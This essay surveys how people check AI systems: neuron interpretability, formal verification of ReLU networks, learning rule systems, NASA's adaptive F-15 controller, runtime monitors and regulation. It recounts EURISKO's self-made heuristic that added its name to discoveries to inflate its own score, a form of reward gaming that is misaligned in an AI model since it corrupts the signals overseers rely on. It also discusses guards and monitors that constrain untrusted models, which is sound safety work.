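Suppose a language model tells an applicant that she cannot have the benefit. If the office's rules had produced this answer, a trace would show that R2 fired because she is a student and "exempt" was not in memory. The paper record of the model's calculation would contain billions of lines, each like "add −0.0021 to the total", and wouldn't show whether being a student made any difference. The person doing the calculation by hand could find out by changing "student" to "nurse" in her letter and redoing it, which would take another 63 years per token. A different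 answer would show that the word mattered in this letter, but not how, or whether it would matter in the next one.

### Neurons that people can read

Researchers therefore look for larger parts of a network that have a meaning. The obvious candidate is the *neuron*, a unit that combines many weighted inputs into one number. A neuron *fires* when that number is far from zero. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that the neuron turns out "not to be a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons seemed to fire for unrelated things. The best-known example, in an image model, fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons mixes unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Many researchers therefore trained a second model to separate the concepts, and studied that model instead.

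*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) suggests that neurons are more readable than this. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, studied Qwen3-32B and counted each neuron's positive and negative values separately. By this count, about 90 percent have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

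Cammarata thinks many of the apparent mixtures grew in an orderly way during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it responded to unrelated text. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak a response must be before the researcher ignores it.

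Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about a password-cracking tool and for another about the author of a Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. They also found that a fact usually depends on many neurons, most of which represent something related to it.

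Two other papers support this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can account for a model's behavior with about as few neurons as separated features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given only a description, a second model could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a passage had made the neuron fire or was random text. Cammarata co-wrote this second paper with colleagues, so it is not independent support for the essay.

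### What readable neurons leave unexplained

The text of R2 is right by definition about when R2 can fire, because the inference engine carries out that text exactly. A neuron's description, however, is a hypothesis that someone formed from examples, and it may fail on text that nobody has tried. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. "Fires for the *Titanic*" is a useful description of this neuron, but someone who relied on it would wrongly predict the model's calculation for a story about a steamboat.

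There are also a great many neurons to follow, even if a reader ignores most of the network at any moment. Ignoring that much may be possible, because when Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 percent of the values they studied to zero for each token, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9 percent limit on added error to 23 models and found that larger models need more neurons. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000, while XCON fired an average of 1,056 rules for an entire order.

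The limit of 2.9 percent is also an average over ordinary text. A weak neuron that doesn't affect the model's output on a thousand newspaper articles might still change its answer to one unusual request. An analyst can ignore such neurons when predicting typical outputs, but not when trying to prove that the model never does a certain thing.

Even if every description were correct, the reader would still have to work out what the neurons do together, which is the same problem that rule bases have. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives an extreme example using *steering vectors*, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal values to push it toward some task. Hewitt produced two steering vectors that each worked well for one task, but whose sum steered the model toward an unrelated task. Hewitt trained the vectors to do this, so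 the result doesn't show how often it happens by accident, but it does show that knowing what two changes do separately is not enough to know what they do together.

Neurons are also only one part of a language model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees that neurons probably don't mix unrelated concepts, but expects mixing in the *residual stream*, the shared set of numbers that layers use to pass results to later layers. If so, a reader could understand each neuron and still have trouble following what passes between them.

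Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how networks work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has moved toward work that can help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehavior that does not appear in a model's written reasoning. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency, so the change is not evidence that full understanding is impossible, but the team is not counting on having it soon.

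### Proving a property of a frozen network

As with a rule base, people can check some properties of a neural network even when they cannot foresee its outputs. A trained network whose weights stay fixed during use is a static system, so an engineer can write it as a formula and search for an input that breaks a property. If the developers train the network further, an earlier proof that no such input exists no longer applies.

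Most work of this kind deals with networks built from *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs. Like the unit in the two-input network above, a ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Once a checker has fixed which of these two cases applies to each ReLU, the whole network is one weighted sum of its inputs, and standard methods can quickly find the largest and smallest values of that sum.

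Suppose a network compares two sensor readings, *x* and *y*, which can each be any number from 0 to 1. It has two units, A = ReLU(*x* − *y*) and B = ReLU(*y* − *x*), and its output is A + B. The designers want to know that the output never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many inputs, so trying them all is impossible. A checker can proceed in several ways:

- **Simple bounds.** The difference *x* − *y* lies between −1 and 1, so A lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of B. The output is therefore at most 2, which does not prove the property. The bound is too high because A and B can't both be positive.
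- **Splitting into cases.** If *x* is at least *y*, then B is 0 and the output is *x* − *y*, which is at most 1. If *x* is less than *y*, then A is 0 and the output is *y* − *x*, which is also at most 1. This proves the property.
- **Sloping bounds.** For any number *t* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*t*) is never more than (*t* + 1)/2. So A is at most (*x* − *y* + 1)/2 and B is at most (*y* − *x* + 1)/2. When the checker adds these, *x* and *y* cancel and leave exactly 1, which proves the property without any splitting.

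Splitting always works for ReLU networks if there is enough time, but 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Checkers therefore calculate bounds first and split only when the bounds are too loose to settle the question. They then calculate tighter bounds for each case and split again if necessary. This method is called *branch and bound*. Many ReLUs never need splitting. If the number going into one always lies between 3 and 8 for the permitted inputs, only the positive case can occur.

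### Collision avoidance and a proof of hardness

In *Reluplex*, an early breakthrough, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) extended the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving sets of linear constraints, to handle ReLUs. Their solver splits a ReLU only when it has to. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. One design for ACAS Xu used a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, and engineers had trained 45 small networks, totaling less than three megabytes, to replace it.

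Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, which give the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It calculates a score for each of five pieces of advice: no turn, or a gentle or sharp turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. One property is that "no turn" never has the lowest score when the other aircraft is straight ahead and coming closer. A person can't confirm this by reading the weights, but it is easy to write down because the inputs and outputs have fixed meanings.

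Katz and colleagues also proved that finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete. The committee puzzle from earlier shows why. Let *a*, *b* and *c* stand for Ann, Bob and Carol, with 1 for a member and 0 for a non-member. Three ReLUs can then detect the three ways of breaking the puzzle's requirements:

- ReLU(1 − *a* − *b*) is 1 if Ann and Bob are both absent.
- ReLU(*a* − *c*) is 1 if Ann is present and Carol is absent.
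- ReLU(*b* + *c* − 1) is 1 if Bob and Carol are both present.

Otherwise each is 0, so their sum is zero exactly when the committee is valid. A network also accepts fractional inputs, such as 0.5 for Ann, so it needs a few more units to detect them. A checker that could always tell quickly whether a network's output can reach zero could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

Finding a counterexample in a neural network is NP-complete, so proving that there is none is coNP-complete. Checking a property of an acyclic rule base with negative conditions is also coNP-complete. So in the worst case, a rule base is no easier to check than a network, even though its concepts have names.

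### Which questions are easy for which models

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compared three types of model in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. One type is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, such as a decision tree. Another is a single weighted sum that gives "yes" above some threshold. The third is a neural network with ReLUs. All the inputs are yes-or-no facts, and "easy" means solvable in polynomial time:

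| Question about one decision | Flow chart | Weighted sum | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few facts would have to change to reverse it? | easy | easy | NP-complete |
| Do these facts guarantee it, whatever the others are? | easy | easy | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | NP-complete | easy | harder still |
| If some facts are unknown, how many ways of filling them in give "yes"? | easy | hard | hard |

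An applicant who was refused a benefit might ask these questions to learn the smallest change that would have led to approval, or whether being a student was enough by itself to cause the refusal. For a network, finding the smallest guaranteeing set is, as far as anyone knows, harder than solving an NP-complete problem, because even checking a proposed set means answering the coNP-complete question in the row above.

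The network is never the easiest model in the table, but each of the other two also has a question that is hard to answer. A flow chart can be easy to follow for any one applicant, yet finding the shortest sufficient reason for its decision can be hard. The table has no column for rule bases. An acyclic rule base with negative conditions can express the same puzzles as a network, so it belongs nearer to the network than to the flow chart, even though its rules look more like a flow chart.

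Many real rule bases are easier to check than networks because most of their rules are irrelevant to any given property. That is why searching for two words was enough to prove that the benefits office refuses only students. In a typical network, each unit sends its result to every unit in the next layer, so almost every weight can affect almost every output, if only slightly. A checker can therefore rarely ignore part of the network without first calculating how much that part could affect the output.

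### What network checkers can do in 2026

Developers of network checkers compare them in a yearly competition. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the July event, which still included the ACAS Xu problems. In 2017, checking these problems took between seconds and days, and some checks never finished. In 2026, three of the tools settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47.

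The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, uses sloping bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent. These are its results on some of them:

| What the networks do | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | The advice suits the situation | 186 of 186 |
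| Certify that a controller is safe | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | The certificate is valid in every permitted state | 12 of 12 |
| Estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | The estimate stays in range, or moves in the right direction | 62 of 62 |
| Draw a vehicle at a requested distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | The vehicle appears at about that distance | 20 of 21 |
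| Label photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to one photograph don't change its label | 160 of 200 |

The number of parameters alone does not determine how hard a network is to check. Some of the networks that draw vehicles are far larger than those that label photographs, but only five of their inputs can vary, so a checker can divide the permitted inputs into small regions and calculate tight bounds for each. The labeling result also understates the tool's general ability, because the people who set those problems had removed the ones a simpler method could prove.

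How hard a network is to check also depends on its form. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen contributed networks that they had rewritten with their program Relusplitter. The rewritten networks give the same outputs as the originals, so the property being checked is still true or false as before, but it is harder to check because fewer ReLUs always stay in one case.

The largest network in the competition, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters and classifies photographs. Each of its verification problems concerns small changes to one photograph, affecting anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 values in the image. A proof about one photograph doesn't apply to any other, so no number of such proofs would show that the network recognizes every picture of a dog. The aircraft and controller properties cover whole ranges of situations, so they are much closer to the kind of guarantee people want from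 a rule base.

Developers can train a network to be easier to check, but it loses some accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen trained six classifiers this way for the competition. One of them labels 84 percent of the images in a standard test correctly. For 66 percent, α,β-CROWN could also prove that changing every color value by up to 2/255 of its range would not affect the label. Another network, trained to withstand changes four times as large, labels only 57 percent correctly, with proofs for 35 percent.

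The checkers themselves make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. Vibecheck, which finished second, gave no such answers and settled 3,108 problems. Two researchers created it in two months, using Anthropic's Claude to write the code.

Rounding is another source of error. Many checkers treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round each result, so a running network can behave slightly differently from the formula that the checker verified. The organizers test every reported counterexample by running the network on it. They have no equivalent test for proofs, and requiring tools to output proofs that a separate program can check is still a long-term goal.

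### Why language models are harder

Nobody can yet check a large language model in this way, partly because of its size. Language models use a design called the *transformer*, and the competition includes two transformers that label images. The people who proposed them kept them small, with two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, because transformers are so hard to check. These networks label only about 60 percent of images correctly. A language model with one billion parameters is about 14,000 times as large.

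The calculations are also harder. A transformer multiplies numbers that depend on one part of the input by numbers that depend on another, which Cedar, Amazon's policy language, does not allow. This multiplication makes bounds looser because the checker has to allow for both numbers varying at once. A language model also runs again for every token, using its earlier output as input, so a property of a 100-token answer involves 100 connected runs. Until 2026, the competition's standard format for properties could not describe several runs of the same network.

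*ZonoGPT* (2026), by Duong, Le and Nguyen, is a step toward checking large GPT-type models, the kind behind ChatGPT. But even with faster checkers, someone would still have to define the properties to check. ACAS Xu's inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can define "straight ahead and coming closer" with a few inequalities. A language model's inputs and outputs are text. Nobody has a formula that picks out exactly the honest answers, or exactly the answers that would help someone make a weapon. Even "the model never refuses a benefit to someone who is not a student" is difficult to write as a formula, because a refusal can be worded in countless ways, some without the word "refuse".

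One set of problems in the competition shows how far people have got with checking networks that process text. Some laws require chatbots to disclose that they are not human when someone asks, so a developer may want a proof that a filter recognizes every version of the question. Marco Casadio and colleagues collected such questions, generated variants of each, and used a language model to turn every sentence into a list of 30 numbers. They found the smallest box containing the lists for each question and its variants. A checker has to prove that a small network with about 4,000 parameters classifies every point in the box correctly.

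Such a proof covers infinitely many points, including some that correspond to no sentence. But it may not cover a wording that Casadio and colleagues did not generate, because the numbers for that sentence could lie outside the box. The proof also assumes that the language model turns sentences into suitable numbers, an assumption that can't be checked in the same way because the model is far too large. The checker proves a property of the boxes, and only testing can show how well the boxes match what people mean by "asking whether this is a robot".

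### Relying less on the part that nobody understands

Rushby, who had studied NASA's backpack program in 1990, later wrote about how to justify trust in AI. *Assurance of AI Systems from a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) starts from the principle that engineers of dangerous systems need an almost complete understanding of how each critical component behaves. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for components built by machine learning, so they recommend trusting such components as little as possible and surrounding them with simpler ones, called *guards*, that prevent unacceptable actions. Engineers can check some guards by conventional methods.

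Suppose the benefits office uses a language model to read applications and propose either "eligible" or "refused". A short program then sends a standard letter, but it sends a refusal only if the applicant's record contains "student". The office can prove, without knowing anything about the language model, that the program never sends a refusal to anyone whose record lacks that word. Amazon's checked policies for AI agents work on the same principle, because they apply no matter what the model inside the agent does.

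Bloomfield and Rushby describe a standard under which a guard must be simple and well understood. A small set of readable rules may not meet that standard, as the backpack program showed, so replacing a network with rules does not automatically satisfy it.

Guards also need correct information. If a network reads scanned certificates to decide who is a student, a misread certificate can lead to a wrongful refusal that the guard allows. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the same difficulty with self-driving cars. A guard can calculate a safe braking distance with ordinary physics, but it first needs the positions of the other vehicles, and usually only machine learning can find them in a camera image. They suggest ways to reduce the trust placed in this step, such as using several different detectors and restricting each to a narrow set of conditions. They accept that some systems will also need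 direct evidence about the AI component, which proofs about networks could help provide.

Finally, a guard needs a rule to enforce. The benefits office can write down that it refuses only students, but nobody can write an equally exact rule for everything a general-purpose assistant must never say. Developers therefore often screen the assistant's answers with another trained model, whose weights are also unnamed.

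## What changes when the rules keep learning?

A proof or a test result applies to the version of a system that someone checked. How much of it survives depends on what can change afterwards:

| System | What changes after the check | What the earlier check still guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules that people edit | The rules, at each edit | For the new version, only what the edit could not affect |
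| A model trained once and then frozen | Nothing inside the model | The same as before, for the inputs that the check covered |
| A system that learns in use | Its own rules or weights | Only properties that the learning procedure cannot break |
| A frozen model with a growing memory | The stored notes that the model reads | Only properties that hold whatever the memory contains |

A proof about a rule base can stop holding as memory grows, even if nobody changes the rules. The proof that the benefits office refuses only students assumed that "student" is in working memory only if it is true of the current applicant. Suppose a programmer stops clearing the memory between cases so that people don't have to give the same facts twice. If a student applies in the morning, "student" is still in memory when a childless nurse applies in the afternoon, so R2 refuses the nurse.

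Many assistants built on language models have a memory of this kind. Their weights stay fixed, but the software saves notes from one conversation and adds them to the input of later ones. A note such as "this office counts apprentices as students" works like a new rule. Developers who tested the model only with an empty memory have no direct evidence about what it will do after reading that note.

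### When the law or the inputs change

Fixed rules can also become wrong without being edited. *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems* (Bench-Capon and Coenen, 1992) gives the example of an old British pension for people who were over pensionable age on 5 July 1948. Pensionable age was 65 for men and 60 for women. In early 1992, an official whose forms gave the claimant's age could have used the rule that men qualified at 108 or over and women at 103 or over. That rule was correct until 5 July, when it would have started to accept people born a year too late to qualify.

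A rule based on dates of birth would not go out of date in this way. It could accept men born before 5 July 1883 and women born before 5 July 1888. But it combines two sections of the law, one that grants the pension and one that defines pensionable age. If Parliament changed the definition, a maintainer who searched the rules for "pensionable age" would not find this one.

Bench-Capon and Coenen therefore recommend writing the rules to follow the structure of the law and linking each rule to its source text. When the text changes, their software puts a warning triangle beside every rule that depends on it. They were still developing this tool in 1992, and it relied on the rules' original authors to record the links.

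They tried their approach on claims for work injuries at British Coal. The company expected up to 100 changes a year, or about two a week: 25 relevant court judgments, 20 new pieces of legislation, 10 technical instructions, 15 changes of company policy and 30 other changes, for example in medical opinion. XCON's maintainers made even more changes, but Digital decided when to launch its own products, while a compensation office cannot choose when a court will reinterpret the law.

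Frozen neural networks have a similar problem when the inputs change, and a careless test can hide it. In *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance* (2021), NASA researcher Guillaume Brat describes networks that find a path or a runway in camera images. Frames filmed a moment apart are almost identical, so a network trained on one and tested on the next will seem more accurate than it is. Brat's team took the training and test sets from separate stretches of video. They also made test sets that differed more and more from the training images, to see how far conditions could change before the network became unreliable.

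### Soar's learned shortcuts

Some rule-based systems write new rules themselves. Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed in the 1980s, does this by *chunking*. When Soar has no rule for what to do next, it searches through possibilities to find an answer. It then stores a new rule, called a chunk, that gives the answer directly when a similar situation comes up.

A chunk summarizes reasoning that the system could already do, but it can become wrong when someone edits the rules behind it. If the benefits office's engine learned in this way, it might refuse a childless student and then add the rule "if the person is a student and has no dependent child, add 'refused'". For now this gives the same decisions as R2 and R3 together. If the office later adds a rule that exempts veterans, R2 will stop refusing student veterans, but the learned rule will still refuse the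 childless ones. An editor who rechecked only the human-written rules would miss this error.

A chunk can also slow the system down, even if its conclusions are correct. *The Problem of Expensive Chunks* (Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1990) explains that testing whether a learned rule applies can take more time than the rule saves. On a magic-square puzzle, Soar learned only five chunks, but the time it took per action rose as much as 25-fold.

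Kim and Rosenbloom (1993) describe how this happens when Soar searches for a route across a grid. With good guidance about which way to go, Soar can find a ten-step route in about ten steps. The chunk it learns may leave out this guidance and require only that the start connects to some point, that point to another, and so on to the goal. To test the rule, the engine has to search for points that fit. If each point has four neighbors, it may have to try 4¹⁰, or just over a million, ten-step sequences. The rule covers every route of that length, but the work of testing it grows exponentially with the length.

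Kim and Rosenbloom propose adding the guidance to the learned rule so that the engine follows only the kind of path the original search took. Tambe and colleagues instead restrict the rule language so that an object can have only one value for each attribute. A point on the grid could then have one "north neighbor" and one "east neighbor", but not four "neighbors". Each learned rule would cover only one sequence of directions, so Soar would need more rules, but each would be quick to test. Cedar's designers at Amazon made a similar choice when they left out features that would make policies hard to check.

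Even rules that are quick to match can slow an engine down if there are enough of them. Dispatcher-Soar, a program that started with 1,819 rules, had learned another 10,112 by 1992. Robert Doorenbos, one of its developers, then improved the matching method so that the engine skipped the later conditions of a rule while the earlier ones had no match. He reported in 1993 that, with this change, two systems could each learn more than 100,000 rules without slowing down much.

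This solved the problem of running so many rules, but not the problem of checking them. Comparing every pair among 100,000 rules takes about five billion comparisons, or nearly an hour and a half at a million per second. If the system repeated them all after learning each rule, checking would soon take up most of its time. Comparing only the new rule with the existing ones takes a tenth of a second. This can find a direct contradiction between two rules, but not a conflict that arises through a chain of several.

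### A rule that claimed the credit

Chunking adds shortcuts, but the method of learning stays fixed. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, from the early 1980s, could change much more of itself. It looked for new ideas in fields such as mathematics and the design of fleets for a naval war game. Its heuristics, or rules of thumb, could create and modify other heuristics. EURISKO scored the worth of each heuristic, raised the score when that heuristic contributed to a valuable discovery, and used the scores to decide what to try next.

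Lenat wrote in 1983 that one of the first heuristics EURISKO created soon reached almost the highest possible score. His team could not see why at first. They eventually found that whenever EURISKO made a valuable discovery, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. The scoring system relied on that list, so the heuristic scored highly without contributing anything.

A check of EURISKO's original heuristics could not have found this fault, because the heuristic that caused it did not exist yet. Adding a safeguard was also difficult, since the heuristics could modify the program's code, including any safeguard in it. Lenat solved this by putting a small part of the program where the heuristics could not change it.

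Another heuristic marked all machine-created heuristics as bad and due for deletion. EURISKO happened to delete that heuristic among the first, which ended the problem, so the program's recovery depended on the order of the deletions.

### NASA's F-15 learns to fly with a stuck tail

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System was meant to help pilots land aircraft with damaged controls. According to *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002), major flight control failures had killed more than 1,100 people over the previous 30 years. The project used a heavily modified F-15 fighter, and its first design included one neural network that was frozen and one that learned in flight.

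The frozen network estimated 44 numbers that describe how the aircraft responds to its controls, such as how strongly it pitches when the tail surfaces move. Engineers trained it on existing data about the aircraft and then fixed its weights. They could test it on separate data that covered the full range of each input, with limits of 15 percent on the largest error and 5 percent on the average. They also had to confirm that loading the weights into the aircraft's computer did not change them.

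The test results applied only to some of the aircraft's possible flight conditions. The training data did not include landing, for example. If the aircraft flew below 5,000 feet, the software gave the network an altitude of 5,000 feet. This kept the input within the tested range, but the network would then produce estimates for an aircraft flying higher than the real one.

Mackall and colleagues could not offer a similarly complete procedure for the network that learned in flight. It was supposed to correct the frozen network's estimates when the real aircraft behaved differently, so its weights would depend on the flight. They wrote that NASA was still looking for methods to verify such networks.

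The second design used only online learning. Three small networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, adjusted the commands to the control surfaces whenever the aircraft did not respond as it should. They did not have to identify what had failed. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes how NASA prepared this version for flight.

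Engineers could not test every set of weights that the networks might learn, but they had a mathematical proof that the weights and the error in the aircraft's response would stay within bounds. The learning rule shows why the weights do:

change in weight = −G × (error × input + L × |error| × weight)

G sets the speed of learning, L is a damping factor, and |error| is the error without its sign. The first part in the brackets adjusts the weight to reduce the error. The second pulls the weight back toward zero, and it pulls harder as the weight grows. Suppose the input always lies between −1 and 1, and L is 0.5. When the weight reaches 2, the second part equals |error|, and the first part can't be larger than that. So if each update is small, the weight can't grow beyond 2, whatever happens during the flight.

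This proof is about the learning procedure, so it covers every version of the network that the procedure can produce. But it does not show that the aircraft will be pleasant or even safe to fly, because a weight can be well within its bounds and still be wrong.

### What the test flights showed

In 2006, two NASA pilots tested the system in flight. To imitate a failure, the software froze the left stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that control pitch and roll. The pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, first without the learning networks and then with them. They rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

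These are the ratings for holding a precise position, as Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, report them:

| Position of the frozen surface | Pilot A, learning off | Pilot A, learning on | Pilot B, learning off | Pilot B, learning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal setting | 5 at first, 3 on a later flight | 3 | 4 | 4 for pitch, 7 for roll |
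| 2 degrees from normal | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 for pitch, 7 for roll |
| 4 degrees from normal | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 for both |

Learning brought some benefits. With the surface 2 degrees from normal, Pilot A found the aircraft quicker to respond, and the networks reduced the unwanted roll during pitch movements by about 30 percent. But Pilot B gave two ratings of 7. Both times, the aircraft began to rock from side to side as Pilot B tried to correct it, which is called pilot-induced oscillation.

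To find the cause, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes took the networks' weights from the end of each test and held them constant in a mathematical model, in effect turning the learning system into a series of fixed ones. They found that a weight in the pitch network was responsible. It reduced the unwanted pitching when the pilot rolled the aircraft, but it also distorted the roll.

A weight in the roll network could have corrected this, but it had hardly changed. The designers had configured the networks to ignore small errors so the networks would not constantly adjust to normal flying. They set the thresholds at 120 percent of the errors seen in fairly aggressive maneuvers in a simulator. The errors during Pilot B's oscillation were below the threshold, so the roll network learned nothing from them. A lower threshold might have helped, but it would have made the system more sensitive to errors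 that don't matter.

Both pilots flew with the same software and the same simulated failures, but the networks ended up with different weights because the pilots moved the controls differently. Anyone testing a learning system therefore has to consider what happened before each input as well as the input itself. The benefits office has eight kinds of applicant, so if its system learned from every case, there would be 8¹⁰, or more than a billion, possible histories after ten applicants.

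The pilots were learning too, which makes the results harder to interpret. Pilot A's rating without the networks improved from 5 to 3 between flights, probably because the pilot had practiced with the failure. In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues suggest using guest pilots who have not practiced with milder failures.

Bomben and colleagues also report that the networks did no harm when nothing had failed, and helped modestly with a different simulated failure that made the aircraft less stable. But the designers had to do a lot of tuning in simulators, which they say contradicts the promise of a system that can cope with unforeseen failures. The tests show that a proof of bounded weights did not ensure good handling, but two pilots and a few kinds of failure are too little evidence to judge online learning in general.

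### Keeping a guarantee while the system changes

The least demanding way to update a system is to recheck only what the change could affect. In the earlier example, 60 yes-or-no facts divided into six modules needed 6,208 checks. If someone edits one of those six modules, and the final module still relies only on the same statement about that module's result, 1,024 checks are enough. This depends on knowing all the connections in the system, including any created by the order in which rules fire.

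Restricting what can change may remove the need for rechecking. Suppose the benefits office lets a program add rules, but a filter rejects any rule that writes "student", or that writes "refused" without requiring "student". The first version of the rules refuses only students. No rule that passes the filter can create a new way to refuse anyone else, so every later version also refuses only students, even if the program adds a million rules that nobody reads.

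The filter protects only that property. For example, the repaired version of R1 ensured that nobody was both eligible and refused, but the program could still add the original R1, which makes everyone with a low income eligible. Some students would then get both decisions again. The program must also be unable to change the filter, as Lenat found with EURISKO.

Limits can also prevent useful learning. On the F-15, one of the pitch network's weights often reached its limit during formation flights, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes think a higher limit might have improved the handling.

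In *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence*, Menzies and Pecheur (2004) warn that learning may make an earlier certification obsolete. When nobody can show in advance that a change is safe, engineers can monitor the system in use. The paper describes one detector that checks for unfamiliar data before it reaches the learner, and another that checks for unusual results before they affect anything else. Each detector must act quickly enough and trigger a response that suits the situation, such as handing control to a pilot.

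Larson and colleagues simulated a fault in which the network suddenly commanded the F-15 to pitch up as far as possible. The first monitor switched the network off when the force on the aircraft reached 6 g, or six times normal gravity. But because the aircraft was already rotating, the force still rose to about 10.5 g.

They therefore added a second monitor, which checks the network's commands instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond. Commands can change quickly within a window, but the window can move only slowly. If a command keeps reaching the edge of the window, the monitor limits it and stops the network from learning. If this continues, the aircraft returns to its conventional controls. In the same simulation, the second monitor kept the force to about 2.3 g.

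The team also had to test faults that began at different moments. For a 20-second maneuver, they ran 40 simulations, starting the fault half a second later each time. They assumed the network could fail at any moment and checked whether the aircraft would survive, so they did not need to predict what the network would learn.

The conventional controls could take over safely in these tests partly because the stuck tail was only simulated. After real damage, those controls might not be able to fly the aircraft, and a monitor might switch off the learning network when the pilot needs it most. In some simulations with the largest failures, the second monitor switched the network off almost immediately.

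### What regulators allow

Regulators have mostly dealt with learning by asking developers to freeze the system, or to describe its future changes in advance.

In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes the second approach. Congress authorized *predetermined change control plans* for medical devices in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024. In the plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. For example, a company with software that detects eye disease might plan to retrain it on photographs from a new camera and release the new version only if it passes a stated test. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

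The US Federal Aviation Administration's July 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes *learned* AI, which is static once training ends, from *learning* AI, which continues to change in operation. Engineers can assess each version of learned AI before it flies, but learning AI would need assurance throughout its use. The roadmap is a plan for developing methods and does not set requirements for aircraft.

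The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has been similarly cautious. As Brat describes it, the agency's first draft guidance, from 2021, covered only supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers. The agency asked for a safety assessment of any change to a system containing such a model. Its March 2024 guidance covered more types of training, but still only for models that developers freeze before approval, not models that learn in flight. A 2024 NASA report on evidence for the safety of machine learning in aircraft also concentrates on static networks trained offline.

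The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, allows high-risk systems to continue learning after sale. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The Act requires developers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect what it learns next. Suppose a learning system wrongly refuses many young parents, and other young parents hear of this and don't apply. The system then has few successful applications from young parents to learn from, and may become even more likely to refuse them.

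Under the Act, a high-risk system needs a new compliance assessment after a substantial modification. Changes from continued learning do not count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and the first assessment covered them. This works for changes a provider can foresee, such as new weights within stated limits. But Lenat could not have specified EURISKO's credit-taking heuristic in advance, because he discovered it only after it had reached nearly the top score.

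## Could a capable AI system be built from rules that people can check?

Engineers have proved properties of rule bases that do narrow jobs, such as deciding who may open a file. Language models can do far more, but nobody can check them in the same way. Researchers disagree about whether one system could be both that capable and that easy to check.

### The case for trying

Writing rules by hand takes a lot of work, so one proposal is to have language models do it. The model would write a program that gives medical advice, rather than give the advice itself. People would examine the program and run checking tools on it before anyone used it. They would not have to trust the model, just as a mathematician can accept a proof without trusting its author.

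Suppose a language model writes 100,000 rules for prescribing antibiotics. A checker might prove that the rules never recommend tetracycline for a child under eight. Testing could not prove this about the language model itself, because nobody can try every way of describing a patient.

Supporters add that building a capable system from checkable rules should be no harder than fully explaining a neural network. A complete explanation of how a network diagnoses infections would amount to a readable program for diagnosing them. If no such program can exist, the network can't be fully explained either. A program written from scratch could also be simpler, because it doesn't have to work the way the network does.

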